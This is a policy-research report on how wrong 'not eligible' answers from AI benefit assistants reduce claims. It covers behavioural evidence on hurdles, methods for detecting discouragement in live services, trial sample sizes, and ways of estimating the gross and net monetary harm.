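The results on schooling and earnings favor the behavioral economists. The results on health fit neither theory neatly, because the people with the most and the least severe conditions both kept applying. The 34 percent figure describes people whom officials first rejected and then approved on appeal, so it would be too high if the closings also led fewer people to appeal. Applications fell by 11 percent among people who didn't speak English and by 6 percent among English speakers, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

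Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the drop in applications to crowding at the remaining offices, 42 percent to other costs of switching offices and 4 percent to the longer drive. Yet average waits at an office grew by only about 5 minutes and processing times by just over 3 days. Time alone would explain the drop only if applicants valued theirs at about $100 an hour, which is implausible for people on such low earnings. Small obstacles seem to have had a much larger effect than a careful weighing of costs would predict.

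Some people found another way to apply. Online applications rose by 14 percent, mostly because more high school graduates applied online, and the number of applicants with a representative rose by 26 percent from a low base. Someone whom an assistant wrongly tells they don't qualify also needs another route, such as a helpline or an adviser, and people with less education may be less likely to find one.

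### Different hurdles, different people

Other studies disagree with the office-closure results and with each other. Kleinman (2026) calls the conflict between the two theories unresolved. The studies that Finkelstein reviews cover many kinds of hurdle:

| Hurdle | Who it kept out |
|---|---|
| Having to apply for cash aid in Indonesia, instead of automatic screening | Better-off households |
| A longer journey to apply for the same aid | No clear further change in who applied |
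| Indiana's troubled switch to phone and online claims from 2007: new applicants | People in less need |
| The same switch: people already on benefits who had to renew | People in greater need |
| Less time to rearrange a missed SNAP renewal interview | People as needy as other recipients, or needier |
| An extra step to enroll in health insurance | Young, healthy and economically disadvantaged people |
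| A more complicated notice about the Earned Income Tax Credit | The poorest people most of all |

The two Indiana results are the most striking because the same change kept out different people depending on whether they were applying or renewing. The Pennsylvania SNAP experiment adds another conflicting result, since its letters mostly brought in people who were somewhat better off.

In *Self-Targeting in U.S. Transfer Programs*, Rafkin, Solomon and Soltas (2023) compared people who received any of eight US benefits with eligible people on similar incomes who didn't, rather than studying a change in a hurdle. The recipients spent less and had lower lifetime incomes, which are better signs of lasting poverty than one year's earnings. According to Finkelstein, they ranked about 15 percentiles lower in spending. Rafkin and colleagues estimate that voluntary claiming gives 50 to 75 percent more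 to the poorest people than automatic payments with the same distribution by income would.

This finding is compatible with the office-closure results, even though it looks like support for Nichols and Zeckhauser. Suppose 80 of 100 people in great need claim, and 40 of 100 people in less need do. Two thirds of the recipients are then in great need. If an office closing stops 16 of the needier claimants and 2 of the others, most of the people it deters are in great need, yet people in great need still make up 63 percent of recipients. Rafkin and colleagues describe the average recipient, while Deshpande and Li describe the people who drop out when claiming gets harder. Those who drop out matter more for estimating who loses out when an assistant gives a wrong answer.

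The comparison also relies on people to report their own benefits, which surveys miss more often for some groups than for others.

Unlike most hurdles, a wrong "no" from an assistant takes no time. To get past it, a person has to doubt the answer and know where to check it. That makes it more like a confusing notice than a long queue, and the tax credit experiment suggests that confusion affects the poorest people most. Finkelstein also cites a Dutch study of health insurance in which people with more income and education made better choices. These are reasons to expect that people with less education will give up more claims because of wrong answers, but the results of the Pennsylvania letters mean we can't assume it.

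### Measuring who gives up after a wrong "no"

The experiment with written cases described earlier could show directly who is deterred if researchers calculated the effect of a wrong answer separately for each group. Suppose 70 percent of both fluent and less fluent English speakers would apply if they saw no answer, but after a wrong "no", only 45 percent of the fluent speakers and 35 percent of the less fluent ones would. The wrong answer then lowers the share who intend to apply by 25 percentage points among fluent speakers and 35 among less fluent ones, a difference of 10 points.

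Detecting a difference in how two groups react takes many more participants than the 390 per answer needed to tell 60 percent from 50 percent. If the difference is 10 points, a study needs about 780 people in each of four sets, or more than 3,100 in total. Researchers should therefore choose one or two group comparisons in advance. Checking a dozen afterwards could easily turn up at least one gap that is due only to chance.

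The study should also record who checks the answer, where they check it and what they find. Two groups might believe a wrong "no" equally often and still lose different numbers of claims because one has easier access to an adviser. That would point to a practical remedy, such as adding the phone number of a free advice service to every discouraging answer. Participants need to see the cases in the language they would normally use, or the study will mix up how people react to an answer with how well they understood it.

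### How small gaps multiply

For a given number of entitled people, the number of claims lost is:

claims lost = entitled people × share who ask × discouragement rate × share of those discouraged who lose a claim

The last share counts only people who would otherwise have claimed successfully. Modest differences at each stage can add up to a large one, as in this invented example:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 relative to group 1 |
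|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled people | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Share who ask an assistant | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Discouragement rate | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Share of those discouraged who lose a claim | 40% | 55% | 1.38 |
| Claims lost | 48 | 132 | 2.75 |

No single gap in the table is larger than 50 percent, but group 2 loses nearly three times as many claims overall. Researchers who studied only one stage could easily dismiss its gap as minor.

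The gaps can also offset each other. If only 20 percent of group 2 asked an assistant, perhaps because fewer of them had used one before, the group would lose 66 claims. That is still more than group 1 would lose, but the difference is much smaller. The difference would grow again as more of group 2 started using assistants, even if the answers stayed the same.

Multiplying the simple averages of each share across all 20,000 people gives 166 lost claims, but the real total is 180. The estimate is too low because the group that asks more often also gets worse answers and gives up more easily. More importantly, the averages can't show that 132 of the 180 lost claims belong to group 2.

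The average discouragement rate can fall while a smaller group's answers get worse. For example, if 10 percent of the entitled people who ask are not fluent in English, their answers could get worse while better answers for the other 90 percent bring the average down.

| Discouragement rate | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers | 4% | 3.5% |
| Less fluent speakers | 12% | 14% |
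| Everyone | 4.8% | 4.55% |

An agency that required a rate below 5 percent would approve both models and prefer the new one. It would see the problem only if it published the rate for each group.

The test would also need enough cases from the smaller group. If 600 entitled cases matched this mix of users, only 60 would come from less fluent speakers. Seven discouragement errors among those 60 would give a rate of about 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 22 percent, too wide to tell whether the new model is worse than the old one. Testers can solve this by writing as many cases for the smaller group as for the larger one, and weighting the results by each group's share of real users when they calculate the overall rate.

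## Detecting discouragement in a live service

An assistant that passed its tests at launch can start discouraging entitled people a month later, because a company updated the model or a government changed the rules. The team running the assistant has the conversations but usually not the benefit records, and an agency evaluating another organization's assistant may not even have the conversations.

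### Why complaints and surveys undercount

A person who believes a wrong "no" doesn't know there is anything to complain about. To complain, they have to find out that the answer was wrong, connect their loss to the assistant and report it. Suppose 1,000 entitled people get a discouraging answer, 100 of them later learn the truth, and 10 of those complain. The team can't estimate the 1,000 from the 10 complaints without knowing what share of people find out and complain. Complaints can also rise when the assistant has not got worse, for example if a charity's campaign about unclaimed benefits leads more people to discover that they got a wrong answer.

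Appeals have a similar weakness. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. He was writing about people who had received an official decision, but someone who gave up after asking a chatbot has no decision to appeal.

Surveys reach people who never complain, but they still count only the harm that people know about. In August 2026 Uswitch, a commercial comparison and switching service, announced in *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) that wrong chatbot advice had harmed more than five million people in the UK. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), a fuller account in a trade publication, reports that 23 percent of AI users said it had caused them a real problem. The problems included embarrassment (30 percent), financial losses (25 percent)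 and health scares (24 percent). The headline total seems to be 23 percent of the 43 percent of adults who had asked a chatbot for personal advice, which is about a tenth of all adults, or a little over five million.

If a chatbot wrongly told a mother that she couldn't get Child Benefit, she would not appear in that total unless she had discovered the mistake. Some respondents may also have blamed a chatbot for losses that had another cause, so the total could understate or overstate lost claims. In the same survey, 18 percent of adults said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion, and these people are the least likely to learn of a mistake.

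Official surveys are also limited to harm that people notice. A European Commission study of consumer harm measured the bad outcomes that people "become aware of" after buying or using something. *Understanding consumer use of generative AI*, by a group of UK regulators called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, also used a survey to measure harm from AI errors.

Satisfaction ratings are even less useful, because a clear and polite wrong answer can please the person who gets it. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports a follow-up survey on GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions from the UK government's website. In the survey, 73 percent of users found it useful and 64 percent were satisfied, apparently out of only 45 responses. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the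 UK government, uses the example of an invented chatbot whose main measures of success are happier users and fewer calls to the helpline. Wrongly telling people they don't qualify could improve both measures, since people who believe the answer have no reason to call. The guidance leaves the accuracy of answers to separate tests.

### Six ways to look for lost claims

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence about lost claims to the strongest.

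| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Personal data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning fixed test cases | Changes that make the assistant fail known cases | Questions that nobody wrote a case for, and what users do | None |
| Expert review of conversations that ended in "no" | Wrong answers to real users | Errors that depend on facts the user didn't give | Conversation logs without names |
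| Recontacting users | Entitled people who were told no and haven't applied | People who don't reply | Contact details and household facts, with consent |
| Linking to application records | Who applied and what the agency decided | Why the others didn't apply | Identity, with consent and the agency's agreement |
| Randomizing an added check or referral | Claims that a correction brings back | Errors in conversations that nobody identified as doubtful | Group assignment and outcomes, usually from linked records |
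| Staggered rollout | The assistant's overall effect on claims | Small effects, and which people lost out | Totals for each area |

### Rerunning the same cases

The team keeps a set of written cases with known answers, built as described earlier, and runs them through the assistant whenever the model, its instructions, its source pages or the benefit rules change. It also runs them on a schedule, in case the model's provider changes something without notice.

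Evaluators should compare the old and new versions of an assistant case by case. If each version wrongly discourages 12 of the same 600 entitled people, the error rate is unchanged, but nine of the new version's errors may be in cases the old version got right. Each of those nine could be the first sign of a problem affecting thousands of users.

When benefit rules change, a team has to update its answer key before scoring more answers, or it will mark newly correct answers as errors. SNAP's income limits change every October, and if USDA ends broad-based categorical eligibility, the correct answer about savings will change in most of the country.

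*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes how the service's developers test each change against reference answers. Experts also read conversation logs, and an automated monitor flags possible problems in live use for people to review. One of the six criteria is factual completeness, which should catch some omissions. Measured accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest tests to 90 percent, and many of the remaining inaccurate answers covered only part of the question.

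That 90 percent is an average across every topic the assistant covers, so it doesn't show how often the assistant wrongly tells entitled people they don't qualify. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the assistant on common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports lower accuracy than the official figure, though on a much smaller set of questions.

Fixed test cases also become less informative if developers keep adjusting the assistant until it passes them. It helps to hide some cases from the developers and to add new ones from real conversations. The US tax agency once had testers pose as callers to check its phone lines, but Daw and colleagues note that these testers asked artificial questions instead of raising real callers' concerns.

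### Reading the conversations that ended in "no"

Automated monitors flag conversations that look unusual, such as those with abusive language or an answer without a source. They may miss a fluent, confident answer that wrongly tells someone they are not eligible, so experts also need to read a random sample of the conversations that ended with the assistant saying a person was not eligible.

Suppose 10,000 conversations in a month end with the assistant telling the user that they can't claim something. The monitor flags 400, and reviewers find that 200 of those users were entitled to what they were told they couldn't claim. They then read a random 500 of the other 9,600 and find 10 more errors, a rate of 2 percent. That implies about 190 errors among the unflagged conversations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 90 to 350. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations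 would have missed about half of the errors.

A judge model can read all 10,000, but its mistakes distort the count here as they do in benchmark tests. *Multiple Proxies*, part of the documentation for the statistics package glide-py, describes a way to correct the judge's count with a small sample labeled by people.

Reviewers should sort conversations by what the user would conclude about claiming, because a search for the word "no" can pick up replies that don't discourage claiming and miss ones that do. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their heating payment. The answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." A user would conclude that they could keep the money, which could be wrong if other income took them over £35,000. A reply such as "That payment is for people who rent" can put off an entitled homeowner without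 containing the word "no". Reviewers also need a separate sample of the conversations not classed as discouraging, to find omission errors.

The rest of the GOV.UK Chat response included advice to check total income, but LITRG worried that people would read only the first line. Reviewers who know the subject will read to the end, so they should record what the opening sentence implies as well as the advice in the full answer.

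Sample sizes shrink quickly when reviewers focus on eligibility. Staff scored 1,084 answers in the larger GOV.UK Chat pilot. If a tenth of those had gone to entitled people asking whether they qualified, and staff had found no discouragement errors among them, the true discouragement rate for such answers could still have been nearly 3 percent.

Some cases also need more than one reader. Propel's *Beyond Average* describes identifying them by having a model read a case as a legal aid attorney, an eligibility worker and a SNAP director. In one invented case, a mother in North Carolina shares an apartment with her ex-partner, whose wages would put her over the income limit if he counted as part of her household. As the attorney, the model gave an 80 percent probability that he didn't count, but as the eligibility worker it gave a 50 percent probability that the case needed further verification.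 Such a wide difference is a reason to send the case to a person.

Propel built only five such cases. All three readers run on the same model, so they share its errors. If the model has an outdated savings limit, all three will probably agree on the wrong answer. The method is useful for finding contested cases but can't replace the random sample.

Privacy rules can limit what reviewers see. GOV.UK Chat tells people not to share personal information and filters out any they do share, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Reviewers rarely need a name, but if a filter also removed ages or disabilities, they would be unable to judge many answers.

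### Going back to users

When the log doesn't show whether someone was entitled, the team can follow up with them. At the start of the conversation, the assistant asks permission for the team to contact the person later. A week or two after the assistant answers "no", the team sends a message offering a fresh eligibility check. The team first asks whether the person thinks they qualify and whether they have applied, because seeing the result could change their answers. It then collects the household's circumstances and applies the current rules, with an adviser handling difficult cases. Anyone who turns out to be entitled gets a correct answer and an offer of help.

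People who don't reply make the result uncertain. Suppose the team contacts 1,000 users and 300 complete the check, of whom 36, or 12 percent, are entitled but haven't applied. If none of the other 700 were in that position, the rate among all 1,000 would be 3.6 percent, and if all of them were, it would be 73.6 percent. Neither extreme is likely, and phoning a random 50 of the people who didn't reply would narrow the range considerably.

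One message may not be enough to get people to seek help with benefits. Penn LDI's *Why More Americans Feel Stuck* describes a randomized trial with 160 patients in two Philadelphia emergency departments. An information flyer alone did not prompt patients to contact a benefits navigator. Among those who got the flyer and text messages over the next two weeks, a quarter contacted the navigator and 18 percent applied to at least one program. The trial was small, so those percentages are rough.

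A text message that names a benefit can reveal someone's finances to anyone who shares their phone, which is dangerous if they share it with an abusive partner. The message should therefore be neutral. The team should also store contact details separately from conversations and delete them once the follow-up ends.

### Linking conversations to applications

People may misremember whether they applied, or be reluctant to admit that they didn't. If users consent, the agency can match them to its records and report whether and when an application arrived, and the decision.

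Analysts need to know the reason for a denial as well as the decision, because people can be denied benefits they are entitled to. Daw and colleagues report that nearly half of all SNAP denials in Missouri were procedural, because applicants couldn't get through to a congested call center to complete a required interview. An analyst who treated every denial as proof of ineligibility would wrongly count some of the assistant's "no" answers as correct.

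Linked records alone can't show that the assistant caused a lost claim. People who heard "no" will apply less often than people who heard "yes" even if every answer is correct. Comparing users with non-users is no better, because people who choose to use an assistant differ from those who don't. In the Chinese hospital experiment, Chen and colleagues linked chatbot logs to hospital records and found that patients who used the chatbot were more likely than others with access to be young, male, employed and visiting for the first time. Among benefit claimants, differences like these could easily have a larger effect on claiming than the assistant does.

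Many services don't collect enough information to match their users to benefit records. Users of GOV.UK Chat sign in with an account that requires an email address but no proof of identity. The email address could be enough to recontact people who agreed to be contacted, but matching them would take more details.

An assistant's operator could protect claimants' data by following the example of a Colorado project. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with millions of unemployment insurance records inside the state labor department's own secure computing system and took out only the results of their analysis. With an assistant, the agency could do the matching and release only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals.

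Users may also fear that a question about savings or a partner will reach the office that pays their benefits. The agreement between the operator and the agency should prohibit using conversations to investigate fraud or enforce immigration law, and the consent form should explain this. Otherwise the people with the most to lose will refuse consent or stop asking questions.

### Randomizing the correction

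No ethics committee should allow researchers to give wrong answers to randomly chosen users and count how many fewer claims they make, even though this would be the most direct way to measure the harm. These users have real decisions to make, and some would lose money for food or rent without ever learning why. The study with written cases described earlier is easier to justify because the households are invented and everyone gets a correction.

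A live trial can measure much the same thing by randomizing an improvement:

1. The assistant answers everyone as usual.
2. The team identifies doubtful conversations, in which the user probably took the answer as a "no" but might be entitled.
3. If it already knows that an answer is wrong, it corrects it immediately and leaves that person out of the trial.
4. For the rest, chance decides who gets an extra eligibility check or a referral to an adviser now and who gets it later.
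5. The team compares claims in the two groups before the later group gets its turn.

Nobody gets worse service than they would have had without the trial. Frontier Economics also suggests randomizing when people get access to an AI system, or who is encouraged to use it, and advises consulting an ethics review committee. Making some people wait is easiest to defend when there are too few advisers to call everyone at once, because a lottery is then a fair way to decide who is called first. The wait should still be short, because SNAP usually pays from the date of application and someone who applies a month later can lose a month of benefits. Anyone close to a deadline should get the check immediately.

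The result is the number of claims the correction brings back. This will usually be lower than the number lost, because some people won't read or trust the correction. The result also depends on where the correction sends people. In Missouri, callers abandoned 32 percent of the calls that reached the SNAP interview queue. A trial that referred people to a line like that might find no effect, and the team could wrongly conclude that the assistant had discouraged nobody.

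### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 11 percent of people in the doubtful conversations claim without a correction and 13 percent claim with one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed in each arm (each of the two groups) is about:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two claim rates. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent cutoff for false alarms and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0979 + 0.1131) / 0.0004, or about 4,100 people per arm.

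Now suppose the team randomizes among all its users, and only 10% of them received a discouraging answer. The correction does nothing for the other 90%, so the average effect shrinks from 2 points to 0.2. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, the trial needs nearly a hundred times as many people.

| Share of people in the trial who had a discouraging answer | Average effect | People needed per arm |
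|---|---|---|
| All | 2 points | 4,100 |
| Half | 1 point | 16,000 |
| A quarter | 0.5 points | 63,000 |
| A tenth | 0.2 points | 390,000 |

The trial in the last row would need 780,000 people. GOV.UK Chat had about 7,800 users, one hundredth of that, in the seven weeks between its soft launch in March 2026 and its official launch in May. Randomizing only among conversations already identified as doubtful is therefore much better. But such a trial can't detect errors outside that group, so the team still needs the random review to estimate how many of those there are.

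Government trials can reach the size in the second row. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing SNAP denial rates* reports a trial with 33,574 online SNAP applicants in late 2023. Text messages linking to a better tool for uploading documents lowered the share denied for incomplete information by 1.1 percentage points.

The average effect also shrinks if people have to accept an invitation to use the eligibility check. If 17 percent of people used it, the same share as used the hospital chatbot, and it raised their claim rate by 2 percentage points, the average effect would be 0.34 points. Each arm would then need about 135,000 people. Putting the corrected answer in the conversation avoids most of this reduction.

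A trial of a stronger correction needs far fewer people. The Pennsylvania letter raised SNAP enrollment by 5 percentage points. If a correction raised claims by the same amount, from 11 to 16 percent, a trial would need about 730 people per arm to detect it.

### Launching in some places first

An agency that hasn't yet launched its assistant can introduce it one county at a time in random order, then compare applications and payments in the early counties with those in the counties still waiting. This is the only one of the six methods that measures the assistant's effect on everyone, including people who hear about a benefit for the first time, and it needs no individual records. Some states will soon be able to try this. Florida lawmakers, for example, included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the state's 2027 budget, according to Axios.

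The comparison gives only the net effect. If the assistant prompts 500 claims and prevents 300 others, the records show a gain of 200 but not the 300 people who lost out. Small effects are also hard to detect. In a county where monthly applications normally vary by 50 either way, a loss of 20 would go unnoticed, although averaging over many counties and months helps. If the agency changes the model halfway through, it should record the date of the change in each county, or it won't know which version it has measured.

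### Assistants whose users researchers have followed

Propel has done more than most organizations to track whether its users receive a payment. More than 5 million people a month use its app to check their SNAP balance, and about 200,000 of them don't receive a deposit they expected. The usual cause is paperwork, but someone who finds an empty card could easily conclude that they no longer qualify.

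Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, published in July 2025, describes two tests. In California, about 1,300 people used a step-by-step form, built with AI-generated code, that helped them work out why their benefits hadn't arrived. In the other test, a chatbot helped about 1,000 people across the country and passed the cases it couldn't handle to staff. Both tools were meant to steer people toward the smallest fix, such as signing a form or sending in a late report, because a new application restarts a 30-day processing period.

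When Propel offered the chatbot, 53 percent of eligible users tried it. Propel compared both tools with randomly chosen control groups and reports "modest but meaningful" improvements in how soon the next deposit arrived and how many people got their benefits back in the same month. This is unusually direct evidence that an AI tool can help people recover payments, and Propel could see the deposits without asking an agency for records. But it did not publish the size of the improvements, the size of the control groups or any margins of error. If each group had 1,000 people and half would have got their benefits back anyway, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 6 percentage points or more, so a modest improvement could be due to chance. Propel's data also doesn't cover people who never applied for SNAP.

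Propel ran a smaller pilot in Colorado in May 2026. Its report, *A bridge to restoring benefits*, says that a former state SNAP administrator spoke to seven households whose deposits had stopped. All seven were still eligible, and all got their benefits back. One was a disabled grandmother who had mailed her renewal on time, but the county had no record of receiving it. Each household also got a grocery gift card, and there was no comparison group, so the pilot can't show what the help achieved. Propel was still analyzing how often people recovered their benefits after only clicking through to the state's contact details.

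A trial in New Haven, Connecticut, comes closest to following an assistant's users from a question to an application. Neilson and Zimmerman (2026), in *Reducing Frictions in Access to Childcare*, registered a plan to study families who didn't get a public pre-kindergarten place. Half would get the usual information. The other half would also get a chatbot in English and Spanish that explains childcare subsidies, and an AI agent that can prepare and submit applications with a parent's permission. School records and surveys would show who applied, who got a subsidy and whose child enrolled.

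The registration dates from February 2026, before the trial began, and contains no results. With 500 families in each group, the trial could reliably detect a rise of about 7 percentage points in the use of a subsidy that 20 percent of families would get anyway. It can't separate the effect of the chatbot's answers from that of the agent's help with forms, and a few wrong "no" answers would change the average too little to detect. Checking the chatbot's logs for "no" answers to families who were entitled would make the trial much more informative about discouragement.

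The Colorado unemployment project shows the value of a control group. The AI tool suggested follow-up questions for the staff who decide claims. Staff rated it highly, and its results were substantially better than the historical record, so a before-and-after comparison would have made it look like a success. But Magesh and colleagues found no improvement in quality or speed over a randomized control group of staff working without it.

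Other projects have published no data on claims. Besides its experiment with prepared suggestions, Nava compared caseworkers who had its chatbot with others who didn't, across six organizations in Los Angeles County. Chen and colleagues report on accuracy, use and the burden on caseworkers, where the results were inconclusive, but not on whether clients received more benefits. In May 2026 Code for America (2026) announced a pilot with Anthropic of a tool that answers government caseworkers' questions about SNAP policy, but gave no outcome data. Caseworkers can already see what happens to each application, so that pilot could track results without recontacting anyone, but only for people who had applied.

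## Calculating the harm

The earlier formula for lost claims combined everything that happens after a discouraging answer into one share. Splitting that share into three makes each part easier to estimate. If an *award* is a claim that the agency approves and pays, then:

lost awards = entitled people who ask × discouragement rate × share who would otherwise have claimed × share of those who give up because of the answer × chance that a claim succeeds

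The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Figure | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people who ask in a year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Get a discouraging answer | 10% | 10,000 |
| Would otherwise have claimed | 40% | 4,000 |
| Give up because of the answer | 50% | 2,000 |
| Would have succeeded | 80% | **1,600** |

If each award is worth $1,800 a year, the 1,600 lost awards cost people $2.88 million in the first year. Some of these people will later find out that they were entitled to the award. If half of the 1,600 claim six months late instead of never, those 800 people lose $900 each and the total falls to $2.16 million.

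The result also depends on how long an award lasts. Over three years, the loss would be $8.64 million if nobody claimed later and $5.04 million if half claimed six months late. Late claims therefore reduce the loss by a quarter over one year but by more than 40 percent over three.

Each share has to be measured among the people left after the previous step. A study might find that half of all readers believe a wrong "no", but those who were about to claim may be harder to put off than the rest. The chance of success is below 100 percent even though everyone in the example is entitled, because some would miss an interview or fail to send a document.

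The example implies 16 lost awards per 100 wrong answers. The estimate from the Pennsylvania callers was 9 to 12 if half the people learn the truth and 17 to 23 if nobody does. So 16 is plausible for a benefit like SNAP.

### Which input matters most

The formula only multiplies its inputs, so raising any one of them by 10% raises the result by 10%. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed.

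| Input | Plausible range | Lost awards | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled people who ask | 80,000–120,000 | 1,280–1,920 | 1.5 |
| Discouragement rate | 5–20% | 800–3,200 | 4 |
| Would otherwise have claimed | 20–60% | 800–2,400 | 3 |
| Give up because of the answer | 20–100% | 640–3,200 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 70–90% | 1,400–1,800 | 1.3 |

The range for the discouragement rate is roughly what a tester would get from 6 errors in 60 entitled cases. With 60 errors in 600 cases, it would narrow to 8–13 percent, or 1,280–2,080 lost awards. That requires only more testing, but narrowing the range for the share of people who give up requires experiments with claimants. Nobody has run these, so the share who give up is now the input that matters most.

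Setting every input to its lowest value gives 112 lost awards, and setting every input to its highest gives almost 13,000. The inputs are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. If we assume the errors are independent and treat each input's range as a 95 percent interval on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is roughly 350 to 4,100 awards, or $0.6 million to $7.3 million a year. An analyst should publish that range beside the $2.88 million estimate.

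### What the money leaves out

Losing one benefit can mean losing others that depend on it. If 30 percent of the 1,600 households also miss a linked benefit worth $600 a year, that adds $288,000, a tenth of the original loss.

People who come back late lose more if they have missed a deadline. Suppose 200 of the 800 late claimants were disputing a decision and missed the time limit. Each would lose the full $1,800 instead of $900, which raises the total from $2.16 million to $2.34 million.

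Hardship is harder to include in the formula. A family that goes without $150 a month may borrow at high interest or fall behind on rent, and paying the benefit six months later won't undo an eviction. Researchers who recontact users could ask about arrears, debt and skipped meals. It is better to report how many people had each problem than to invent a dollar value for it.

A dollar is also worth more to a poorer person. Economists often allow for this by multiplying each household's loss by a weight:

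weight = (reference income / household's income)^*ε*

Here *ε* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0, though for comparing present and future costs.

Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) recommends limiting the weights to at most 5 for the poorest and at least 0.2 for the richest, so that a few very low incomes don't dominate the result. Households reach those limits at incomes of about $14,000 and $140,000, which implies an *ε* of about 1.4. The report describes the limits as arbitrary, and the limit of 5 will affect many people on means-tested benefits. Incomes should be after tax and benefits and adjusted for household size, because leaving out benefits makes poor households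 look poorer than they are and inflates their weights.

Weighting can reverse the ranking of two assistants. In this invented comparison, the reference income is $40,000.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by households on $20,000 | $0.48 million | $1.60 million |
| Lost by households on $40,000 | $2.40 million | $0.60 million |
| **Total** | **$2.88 million** | **$2.20 million** |
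| Weighted total, *ε* = 1 | $3.36 million | $3.80 million |
| Weighted total, *ε* = 1.4 | $3.67 million | $4.82 million |

Y does less harm than X in unweighted dollars, but more if a dollar to the poorer households counts for more than about $1.60. All the published values of *ε* put the weight above that, so anyone who accepts weighting should prefer X. But weights are politically contested (the Trump administration rescinded the US guidance on them in 2025), so an evaluator should show both the weighted and unweighted totals.

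### Compared with what?

The number of people who "would otherwise have claimed" depends on what the wrong answer is compared with. The 40 percent in the example is the share who would claim after a correct answer. An agency deciding whether to launch the assistant instead needs to know how many people would claim if it didn't exist.

Suppose the assistant answers the other 90,000 people correctly and 36,000 of them claim. Of the 10,000 it misleads, 2,000 claim anyway. That makes 38,000 claims and, at an 80 percent success rate, 30,400 awards. The table compares this with four alternatives, again with invented claim rates.

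| What all 100,000 people use instead | Share who claim | Awards | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect adviser | 40% | 32,000 | 1,600 fewer |
| A web search | 36% | 28,800 | 1,600 more |
| An overloaded helpline | 33% | 26,400 | 4,000 more |
| No advice | 30% | 24,000 | 6,400 more |

The same assistant looks harmful compared with a perfect adviser and very useful compared with no advice. The comparison with a perfect adviser shows how much the assistant could improve, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to launch, since no agency can provide perfect advice to 100,000 people.

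The realistic alternatives to the assistant also have faults. A web search could lead to Alaska's outdated page on savings limits, and a third of callers may hang up before anyone answers, as they did in Missouri's SNAP interview queue. Small differences in how well the alternatives work can reverse the comparison. If 39 percent of people claimed after a web search, the assistant would produce 800 fewer awards than search instead of 1,600 more. Evaluators therefore need to measure how many people claim without the assistant, for example by introducing it in some counties before others.

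### Gross and net harm

The assistant's gain of 6,400 awards over no advice is a *net* figure that combines losses and gains to different people. With no advice, 3,000 of the 10,000 misled people would have claimed. Half of those 3,000 give up, including 1,200 who would have succeeded. Those 1,200 lost awards are the *gross* harm. Another 7,600 people get awards they wouldn't have claimed on their own.

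One view is that only the net effect should decide whether to use the assistant. Withdrawing it would spare 1,200 people a loss, but 7,600 others would miss out on an award. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising policies, similarly tells officials to compare options by their value to the whole population. That value includes justice and distributional effects, so the guide doesn't support simply counting awards.

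The opposing view is that a gain to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another. The 1,200 would have claimed money they were entitled to, but lost it because they trusted the answer. None of the 7,600 will compensate them. If most of the people who lose out struggle with English and most of those who gain are fluent, the service can make an existing disadvantage worse while the total still shows a net gain.

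The net effect is the better basis for deciding whether to launch or withdraw an assistant, because the people it would help count as much as the people it would mislead. But a net benefit doesn't justify leaving errors alone, since the 7,600 gains don't depend on the wrong answers and a developer can correct those answers without losing the gains. The gross figure shows how much there is to recover and how many people may be owed a correction. A public agency has a particular duty to people misled by its own assistant.

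### The cost of a false "yes"

False encouragement wastes the applicant's time and the agency's. If the agency mistakenly pays the claim, the applicant may have to repay money they have already spent on rent or food.

Suppose 50,000 people who aren't entitled ask the same assistant, 6 percent of them get a false "yes", and 40 percent of those apply because of it. That produces 1,200 wasted applications. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo valued the time needed to apply for SNAP at $75. If staff time costs another $125, and 5 percent of these applications lead to a wrong payment that does $1,000 of harm when the agency reclaims it, each wasted application costs $250 on average. The total is $300,000, about a tenth of the harm from wrong "no" answers in the main example.

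That could be too low if the agency is already overloaded. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand to the public's use of AI. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Only nine cases concerned benefits and social protection. The paper describes the impact so far as moderate. Because it relies on what officials and others believed, it can't show how much of any surge AI caused.

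Several UK bodies described the same pressure in 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates freedom of information (FOI) requests, in which people ask public bodies for documents. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports that requests have become more numerous and more complex, and that some misquote the law.

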